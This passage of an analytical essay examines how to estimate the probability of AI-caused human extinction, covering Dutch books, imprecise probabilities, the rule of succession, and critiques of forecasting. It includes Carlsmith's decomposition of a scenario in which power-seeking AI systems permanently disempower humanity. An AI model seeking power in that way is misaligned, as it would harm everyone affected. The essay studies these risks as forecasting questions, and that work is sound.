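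The argument also depends on the converse, that prices which obey the laws never permit a Dutch book. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955. If it were false, people might be open to sure losses even when their prices obeyed the laws.

The link between credences and betting prices is much weaker. As Hájek notes, someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may gamble at terrible odds without being confident of winning, and the link also fails when nobody can verify the outcome. In the extreme case of human extinction, a bet that pays afterwards is worthless even to someone certain of doom. A bet that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth the same as an unconditional promise of $1, because the money would be useless otherwise. The first bet is therefore priced at zero and the second at $1, whatever the buyer believes.

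An optimist and a pessimist can bet on human extinction by having the optimist pay now and the pessimist repay with interest if humanity is still here in 2100. But someone who puts the risk at 10% should agree to repay only about 10% more than someone who puts it at 1%. Over 74 years, that changes the annual interest rate by roughly 0.13 percentage points, which is too small to separate from everything else that affects what people will pay to borrow.

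Getting from a set of bad bets to a sure loss requires assuming that someone who would accept each bet separately would accept them all together. You could also refuse to bet. Even if losing money shows that you are bad at gambling, showing that your beliefs are at fault takes a further argument. Torture for breaking the laws of probability would also give you a reason to obey them, as the philosopher David Christensen has pointed out, but it would not be evidence that your beliefs were defective.

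Brian Skyrms and others, following a remark of Ramsey's, answer that the bets only illustrate the real fault, which is valuing the same thing differently depending on how someone describes it. This argument applies to extinction better than the bookmaker version does, because a model that assigns 10% to extinction and 95% to survival has given two different answers to one question, whether or not anyone could collect on a bet.

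So the argument makes a reasonable case for *coherence*, meaning obedience to the laws of probability, but it doesn't support any particular number. A person is safe from a Dutch book whether they give extinction and survival 10% and 90%, 0.001% and 99.999%, or 70% and 30%. Coherence does connect answers to different questions. For example, extinction by 2050 can't be more probable than extinction by 2100. Researchers can use such connections to test language models without waiting for an outcome.

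Of all the probabilities someone might give, the betting arguments come closest to ruling out 0%. Abner Shimony showed in 1955 that someone who gives zero credence to a logically possible event will accept bets that can lose but never win. For instance, someone certain that AI won't cause extinction would give away a bet that pays out if it does. Hájek reports the obvious reply that this person isn't troubled by a loss they are sure won't happen.

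### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the best-known case against using such numbers. They largely accept that a unique event can have a probability, so their case doesn't depend on these philosophical disputes. They argue that nobody can justify a particular estimate of extinction risk from AI well enough for a government to act on it. You are free to ignore the odds someone offers you on a horse race, but a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify an estimate in only three ways, which are past cases, a model of how the event would come about, and personal judgement backed by a track record.

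Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well past cases predict future events. Coin tosses are highly predictable from earlier tosses. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are harder to predict, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro would have belonged to classes such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Extinction from AI is much harder still to predict. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

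Critics accept that the reference class problem is a matter of degree. No event has a uniquely correct class, so if lacking one ruled out a probability for extinction, it would rule out insurance estimates too. The problem is serious when the estimate changes a lot with the choice of class. A forecaster can also look for precedents for parts of the event instead of the whole. But estimates for extinction vary greatly between classes, and the parts with good precedents aren't the ones people disagree about most. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) also supports the critics, finding that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions made together but can't solve it for an individual case.

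A good theoretical model can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They can work out how frequency falls with size and extrapolate to large impacts. Data from nuclear tests then help to estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as far shakier than the asteroid calculation. It also leaves out loss of control.

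The asteroid estimate involves more judgement than this contrast suggests. Suppose a model puts the annual risk from some hazard at one in a million, and there is one chance in a thousand that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really 1%. That possibility alone adds ten in a million, ten times the model's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a similar point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and conclude that forecasters who allow for it can only be guessing. If so, some guessing goes into every estimate of a very rare disaster, including those governments already use. The critics are still right that guessing makes up nearly all of the estimate for AI.

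Without past cases or a model, forecasters have only their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates feelings dressed up as numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave answers indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. Participants gave these estimates after months of trying to persuade each other. In their written reasons, they mostly speculated about how an AI takeover might happen, much as anyone else would.

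Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an ordinary track record, even a good one, can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One reports every probability exactly, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower and is otherwise exact. To be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would score better, you would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

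Those totals are enormous because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the tiny difference in their skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. By my calculation, roughly 110,000 questions are then enough under the logarithmic score, and only the 1,100 or so with true probabilities below 1% affect the comparison. The Brier score needs slightly fewer. A large tournament on rare events could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration. The reference class problem would remain, because we would still need evidence that people who are good at forecasting rare floods or bank failures are also good at forecasting extinction.

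Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect exaggeration. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that proper scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting the mean of the risks they consider possible, when the median may be closer to their true belief. I don't find this convincing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The median is 0.1%, but given those beliefs the probability of extinction is the mean, about 5.1%. A government that heard only the median would not learn about the possible 50% risk, which accounts for nearly all of that 5.1%.

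### Decisions without a stated number

A decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a policy costs $1 billion and would reduce the risk of human extinction by a tenth. Suppose also that a government values avoiding extinction at $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output. If q is the risk, the policy's expected benefit is q × 0.1 × $100 trillion, which exceeds its cost when q is above 0.01%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the policy because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%.

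In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), then a product manager at Metaculus, argues that openly stated probabilities can be useful for policy even for unique, long-run events. Hickman says they make forecasters accountable for their claims about AI progress and can be used alongside scenario planning.

Leonard Savage gave the idea of implied probabilities a formal basis. He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if they had definite probabilities and were maximising expected utility. But real governments rarely meet those conditions. They may spend heavily on guarding against one catastrophe and ignore another of the same size, and then no single set of probabilities fits what they do. A single refusal also sets only an upper limit on the implied probability, so it fits a risk of 0.009% as well as a risk of one in a billion.

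A government might also refuse for reasons unrelated to q. It could think that the policy won't work, or that it has no right to impose such a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor make both arguments. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The second claim needs its own support, since it compares the probability of extinction with and without the restrictions. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This seems sensible where such policies exist, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to adopt an expensive policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is high.

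### The partly seen die

If many numbers are defensible, one option is to keep all of them. An *imprecise probability* represents a state of belief by a set or range of probabilities instead of a single one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), introduces the idea with a die. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.)

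Suppose you have seen three of a die's six faces. One has a star and two are blank. Each of the other three may or may not have a star, so the die has between one and four stars, and the probability of rolling a star is somewhere from 1/6 to 4/6. You could get a single number by assuming that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones, which gives 1/3. You could equally well assume that each unseen face has an even chance of a star, which gives 5/12. The difference comes entirely from the assumptions.

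Someone with the full range would pay up to about 17 cents for a bet that pays $1 on a star, and would sell that bet for no less than 67 cents. Between those prices, they would neither buy nor sell. This drops the usual assumption in the Dutch book argument that a person's highest buying price equals their lowest selling price.

Lohn's own proposal uses a related theory of evidence by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the star, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them represents ignorance, so Belief in a claim and Belief in its negation needn't add up to one. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, you have 80% Belief in his guilt but zero Belief in his innocence, because the other 20% is the chance that the witness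 is unreliable, which isn't evidence that he is innocent.

An analyst can write a person's view as three numbers that add up to one: evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance. The die, for example, is written [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts these to a probability by dividing the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against, which assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. By this method, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a 25% chance of catastrophe, although the second represents someone who knows almost nothing. Splitting that person's ignorance evenly between for and against would give almost 50%.

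This form can also change what a disagreement appears to be about. Lohn cites a study in which a group of people concerned about AI put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. If the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe, with the same Belief of 0.0005, and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, since nobody asked them. The brief therefore recommends asking not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

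Combining several people's views is harder. Lohn gives an example with two invented experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and then choose a rule for combining the two views. Dempster's rule discards the part where the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest. Yager's rule counts that part as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling produces a compromise between experts who have looked at the same evidence.

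| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
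| Evidence against, with each expert 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two opinions give a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Dempster's and Yager's rules also require independent experts, and ignoring this can badly distort the result. For example, if 241 language models all answer 10% and Dempster's rule combines them as if they were independent, the combined Belief in catastrophe is practically 1 if the other 90% is ignorance, and practically 0 if it is evidence against catastrophe.

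Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always best, that some produce paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability when sources conflict. People may also judge the strength of evidence no more accurately than they judge probabilities. Lohn argues that these tools communicate risk better, and I think the two extra questions are useful even to someone who never uses the combination rules.

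### What ranges cost

Evidence is sometimes certain to widen a range of probabilities, whatever it turns out to show. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993.

The partly seen die can show how. Someone rolls it behind a screen and also tosses a fair coin. Your probability for heads is exactly 1/2. An honest assistant then tells you whether the two results "match", meaning heads with a star or tails without one. Let s be the probability of a star. If the results match, the probability of heads becomes

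½s / (½s + ½(1 − s)) = s.

If they don't match, your probability for heads becomes 1 − s. You know only that s lies between 1/6 and 4/6, so your probability for heads runs from 1/6 to 4/6 after "match" and from 2/6 to 5/6 after "no match". Before the report, you would have paid 45 cents for a $1 bet on heads. Afterwards, you would pay at most 33 cents whichever report you got, and you could have predicted this.

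One defense of the widening is that the report ties the coin to a die you know little about, so perhaps you should be less sure about the coin. But it is odd to know that free, truthful information will leave you less able to act, and a person with this kind of credence may have reason to avoid hearing it.

Ranges can also fail to settle a choice. Take the policy that is worth adopting if the risk of extinction exceeds 0.01%, and suppose your range runs from 0.001% to 10%. Part of the range favours the policy and part opposes it. You could treat both choices as permissible, but then the range hasn't helped you choose. You could decide by the worst case, but then you are acting on 10% and ignoring the rest of the range. Höltgen suggests that ranges let people choose according to their aversion to risk, which is reasonable, but it means that their attitude to risk settles the choice where the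 probability could not.

A range can also be too wide to be useful. Höltgen calls a set of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen falls between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. By this definition, a forecaster who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is always calibrated. Any method that rewards ranges for containing the truth must therefore also penalise them for being wide, and someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Whether a chatbot should show its users a range also depends on how people interpret ranges.

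### What calibration can mean for one event

One answer is that calibration describes the forecaster rather than individual forecasts. Höltgen holds this view, which Dawid's definition also suggests, and shows why a forecaster's record can be informative. If a method's predictions are too high by an average of 20 points across a large population of questions, at most about 10% of possible samples of 200 questions would show an average error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. This calculation helps only if the new question resembles a draw from the same population. Höltgen thinks a good record gives some reason to trust a single further prediction, but that for a few very grave decisions it is too much to assume the predictions will be calibrated.

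Another answer, given by Keynes and later by Rudolf Carnap, is that a probability expresses how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. A credence of 10% is then right if the evidence supports extinction to that degree. Such a probability makes sense for a single event and can be assessed without knowing the outcome. This view also fits the demand by Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasters explain the basis of their numbers. A model that merely repeated the 10% from a survey would do badly by this standard unless the respondents had good reasons for their answers. But there is no agreed way to measure how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Even for the die, where all the evidence is available, there are arguments for both 1/3 and 5/12.

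The remaining answer is that calibration has no meaning here. Richard von Mises, a stricter frequentist than Reichenbach, held that talk of a single event's probability is meaningless, so a model's 10% for extinction would be neither accurate nor inaccurate. De Finetti thought that people can have a credence about anything, but he reached a similar conclusion about accuracy because he thought no fact makes a credence correct. Someone who agrees with him can criticise a model as inconsistent if it gives extinction 10% and survival 95%, which add up to more than 100%, but not if it gives them 10% and 90%, or 60% and 40%.

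## How can a number be reached when no reference class fits?

Forecasters without an agreed base rate can still reach a number by counting the years in which the event hasn't happened, borrowing rates from loosely similar cases, breaking the event into steps, or averaging over rival views of how the world works. Each method depends on a judgement that can change the answer by a factor of ten or more, so it helps to know where that judgement enters.

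### Counting the years without the event

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely an event is in the next period if it has failed to happen in all n periods so far. He supposed that the event has the same unknown probability p in every period, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. The probability of n periods without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long quiet run makes small values of p more credible. Averaging p with these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, gives

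∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

The *rule of succession* gives an event that has not happened in n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next year. To apply it to "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century?", you have to decide when the count begins. If you start in 1946, when ENIAC, an early electronic computer, went on public display, 80 years give 1/82, or 1.2% a year. If you start in 2012, when deep learning took off, 14 years give 1/16, or 6.3% a year. Over the 74 years left in the century, the rule gives 74/(n + 75), which is 48% if you start in 1946 and 83% if you start in 2012. Starting from the origin of our species, roughly 300,000 years ago, gives 0.02%. This longest count has a further weakness, because anyone able to do the counting belongs to a species that survived and would find no extinctions in its record even if the risk had been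 high.

Much of the trouble comes from Laplace's starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance that the event happens in the first period, however long a period is. If each period is a day, the event is almost certain to happen within the first 30 years. If each period is a year, the chance of it happening in that time is 97%, and if each period is 30 years, the chance is 50%.

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson adapted the rule to estimate when AGI will arrive. He considers a 50% chance on the first trial implausibly high, so he lets the forecaster choose a *first-trial probability*, f, using common sense and relevant reference classes. The forecaster also chooses the start date, the length of a trial, and how quickly failures lower the estimate. In the simplest version, the chance in the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 1/f), which is Laplace's rule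 when f is 1/2. If f is 1/300, then 80 years without the event give 0.26% a year and 14 years give 0.32%, so the start date makes little difference. But if f is 1/3,000, both figures fall to about 0.03%, so the estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's judgement about f.

Past projects can guide the choice of f for AGI, but it is easy to pick an unrepresentative set. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson mentions a list of some of the quickest and most dramatic technical advances, which took more than 50 years on average. The list leaves out the many projects that failed, so a rate based on it would be too high. There is no comparable list for extinction.

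Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the semi-informative priors approach treats each calendar year as a trial with the same chance of success. A commenter on another copy of the explanation objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial". The objection is stronger for extinction than for AGI. The AI systems of 1986 could not have killed everyone, so humanity's survival that year is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction from AI in 2040, but the rule of succession counts it as a full trial.

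### Patterns that have already broken

Language models can make a similar mistake on ordinary questions. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes forecasting agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 that kept predicting a historical pattern would continue after the reason for it had gone. One question was whether the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Council had amended them every two or three months that year, and the agent gave a probability of 95% in both of two runs. The Council did not amend them again until March 2026.

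The Council's September package had been comprehensive and timed to an October deadline, so the Council had little reason to act again before the new year. The agent had found this information and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it still dismissed a long pause as contrary to the established pattern.

Following a pattern can make a forecast too low as well as too high. An agent gave a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million ballots, because no mayoral election had done so since 2001. This one was unusually competitive, and 2.2 million people voted. After the Argentine peso fell 6.5% in five days, another agent gave an 85% chance that it would fall at least 8% by the end of the year. The agent had noted that an election was six days away and that the incumbent was ahead, which would normally help the currency. The peso jumped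 after the election and ended the year about 5% down.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, picked these cases from its agents' failures, so they don't show how common the error is, although the post's author reports seeing it more often than the reverse. The error could matter a great deal in forecasts of extinction. Humanity has survived every year so far, but people who worry about AI think it may end that pattern, so an agent that simply extends the pattern assumes they are wrong.

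### Borrowing from several classes

A forecaster who can't find one good reference class can use several poor ones, weighted by relevance. The table shows two invented forecasters who apply the same three classes to extinction by 2100.

| Reference class | Chance taken from it | Weight, forecaster A | Weight, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal species in natural conditions, which last about a million years each | 0.007% | 60% | 30% |
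| Major technologies, if none of 30 has ended humanity (rule of succession) | 3.1% | 39% | 50% |
| Large mammals in the Americas after humans arrived | 75% | 1% | 20% |
| Weighted average | | 2.0% | 17% |

The forecasters agree about every rate, but their estimates still differ by a factor of eight. Most of B's 17% comes from the large mammals, which are a loose comparison because they died out over thousands of years and a changing climate may have contributed. The 3.1% is no more reliable, since it would be 8.3% if only ten inventions counted as major and 1% if a hundred did. With this method, the most dramatic class tends to dominate the average even at a modest weight, and no data determine what that weight should be.

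Asking language models to reason this way has helped only a little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions that resolved that December. The table gives the change in Brier score for five of the instructions that were added to a plain request for a forecast. A negative number is an improvement.

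| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so even the best of these changes was small. In the main analysis, only the harm from Bayesian reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain. A simpler analysis also found real gains from the first two instructions, but not from using several reference classes. With Bayesian reasoning, forecasts were on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request, and the extra confidence wasn't justified. In a second experiment, which included OpenAI's early reasoning models, Schoenegger and colleagues tried more elaborate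 prompts. None of them reliably helped, and one written by superforecasters, which asked for odds conditional on related events, made forecasts worse.

Newer models may respond differently. But telling a model to start from the base rate can help only if it has a suitable one. For extinction, it would have to choose among reference classes like those in the first table.

### Multiplying steps

The probability of some unprecedented events is easier to estimate by treating the event as a chain of steps. The probability that A, B and C all happen is the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given both. Small differences in the steps' probabilities compound quickly. Five steps give 3% at 0.5 each, 8% at 0.6 and 33% at 0.8.

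The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known decomposition of AI risk. It splits the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces what human civilisation could become. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports estimates for these steps from superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment.

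| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
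| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

The breakdown shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters were more worried about the first three steps and far less worried about the rest. Their low figure for the last step partly reflects a moral judgement about how bad permanent disempowerment would be.

For a question about extinction, the last step becomes the chance that everyone dies if humans lose power. The first five steps give 5.4% on Carlsmith's figures and about 0.5% on the superforecasters'. If half of such takeovers killed everyone, the risk of extinction by this route by 2070 would be 2.7% or 0.26%. Neither figure covers the last 30 years of the century.

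Carlsmith does not treat the numbers as precise. When he used low and high estimates for every step, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations seemed salient, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

### How a chain goes wrong

In 2016, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* in response to a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance while prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

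Yudkowsky thinks that Silver failed to imagine how much his view of the later stages would change if Trump passed the early ones. This error can be large. Suppose that five steps towards catastrophe all depend on whether it is hard to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and that there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Every step then looks 60% likely beforehand, and multiplying five of these gives 8%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is 30%. Each step that happens is evidence that the problem is hard, so the probability of the next step should rise each time, from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

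People may also be reluctant to state probabilities as high as 89%. If they prefer middling numbers, splitting any event into more steps will lower the overall probability they calculate. The superforecasters' answers are consistent with this. When asked for the probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, they said 1%, five times the product of their answers to the separate steps. But the gap doesn't measure the bias exactly, because the product of the median answers needn't equal the median of each forecaster's product.

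Carlsmith tried to guard against the effect by rewriting the argument with three steps. He assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith therefore calls his product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his steps. He also deliberately excludes cases where people use AI to do the harm, which the extinction question arguably includes. If the chain has a 5% chance, and other routes have a 4% chance when the chain fails, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.8%.

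*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding routes can produce the opposite error. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been under 10%. A forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities such as 1% will overestimate the risk when listing routes to catastrophe and underestimate it when listing the steps catastrophe requires.

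None of this makes multiplication invalid. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that one route was far more likely than the others. He wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. The blogger niplav, who lists published decompositions and their critics, also asks whether decomposition improves on estimating the outcome directly. The best evidence on language models is Schoenegger and colleagues' test, where breaking events into parts made no clear difference.

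### Language models as estimators

Large risk models need hundreds of such estimates, and few experts know both AI and the field at risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes using language models as estimators. The paper calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain completes, and the resulting harm.

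*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), a companion study, applied this to cyberattacks. It compared nine human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five different specialists. Both estimated how AI would change each part of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company.

The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The risk is the product of all these estimates, so the gaps multiply. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each 70% lower, the total is 37 times lower. The experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk was in fact sometimes more than ten times the model's. Agreement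 on most of the steps therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on the total, and nobody knows whose total was closer to the truth.

The model also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less, though it should help them at least as much as a weaker one. Murray and colleagues described each AI's capability by naming the hardest benchmark task it could solve, and told the model that the AI could solve all the easier ones too. The estimates may have reflected how relevant the named task was to the attack, or the researchers may have ranked the tasks wrongly.

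In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which panellists give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary and revise. Again, the models tracked the experts on probabilities but diverged from them on the numbers of attackers and attempts. This time Opus 4.1 gave higher figures than the experts when the attackers' AI was very capable, so language models don't always underestimate quantities.

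One disagreement came from the wording of the question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted the average payment adjusted for AI, but four of the five simulated panellists on each model started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the experts' median. Anyone who multiplies steps can make this mistake by counting a payment rate again when another step already includes it.

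Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models on questions with known answers, the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. With the names of the agents and benchmarks removed, the models did far worse, and on two of the three benchmarks their estimates tended to be higher when the true rates were lower. The ranges they gave contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

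Across three expert studies, including one on melting ice sheets, the models' estimates were closest to the experts' near known baselines and diverged on longer extrapolations. In the ice-sheet study, the two models' estimates for the year 2300 under high warming differed by a factor of 2.6. Estimating the probability of extinction from AI requires a much longer extrapolation than any of these.

### Averaging over rival views

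Sometimes people disagree about the steps because they have different pictures of the whole situation. The forecaster in the previous section had two such pictures. She gave 90% weight to one in which the risk was 0.1% and 10% weight to one in which it was 50%, so her overall estimate was 5.1%.

Halving the weight on the alarming view to 5% gives an overall risk of 2.6%, and doubling it to 20% gives 10.1%, but cutting the reassuring view's risk from 0.1% to 0.01% leaves the overall risk at 5.0%. The typical mistake is to give a view a round weight, such as 10%, out of politeness. Giving even a 2% weight to a theory on which extinction is certain makes the overall probability of extinction at least 2%.

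This method lets a forecaster use new evidence to update the weights long before the century ends. Suppose the alarming view implies an 80% chance of a serious loss-of-control incident by 2030, and the reassuring view implies 20%. If the incident happens, the weight on the alarming view rises from 10% to 31%, and the risk of extinction from 5.1% to 15%. If it doesn't happen, the weight falls to 2.7% and the risk to 1.4%.

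Real views can be further apart than these. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 forecasters and experts who worked together on their disagreement about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Weighting the two estimates equally gives 10%, and giving the concerned group's estimate a 10% weight gives 2.1%.

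### Do means mislead?

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay by Bates, argues that means are misleading when forecasters multiply uncertain probabilities. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain, assuming that AGI is invented. Multiplying the mean answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI.

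Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts by drawing one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers together. A single low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't offset it because a probability can't exceed 100%. About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean (the 5,000th root of their product) was 1.6%, which Bates presents as the best estimate of the risk.

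The simulation shows well how widely the answers could spread, but its geometric mean of 1.6% isn't the probability of catastrophe. If each of the 5,000 simulated forecasts is the true risk in one possible world, and all those worlds are equally likely to be ours, then the probability is the simple mean, which Bates puts at perhaps 15%. Among 1,000 worlds drawn from the simulation, about 150 would therefore suffer a catastrophe, rather than the 16 implied by the geometric mean.

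Bates supports the claim with an example from the writer Scott Alexander. God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, or none if it lands tails. The mean is 5 billion, yet seeing none would be no surprise. If heads instead means human extinction and tails means safety, the mean of 100% and 0% is 50%, which is exactly the chance of extinction, while the geometric mean is zero. The mean is misleading in Alexander's example because there can be billions of civilisations, so their expected number is a poor guide to the chance of seeing any. Extinction can happen at most once, so its expected number equals its probability.

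Bates is right that the spread matters for planning. If the risk is probably small but possibly enormous, research that shows which it is could be very valuable, and a government might want a separate plan for each case. "The risk is probably below 3%" and "the probability of catastrophe is 15%" can both be true, and a user who hears only one will miss something important.

The simulated worlds are also partly artificial, because drawing each step from a different person breaks any link between the answers. Bates acknowledges that the method fails when the steps are correlated. Someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to control may well give high answers at every step. Such a link could explain why respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the product of the average answers for each step.

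Medians and geometric means are better used to summarise a group's estimates. The simple mean of a survey is the probability of the event only for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, and a few careless answers of 100% can raise it a lot. For the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, the simple mean is 10% and the geometric mean is 1.5%. Choosing between these means involves deciding how far to trust each group. But once a forecaster has assigned weights to the possible risks, only the weighted mean gives the probability of the event.

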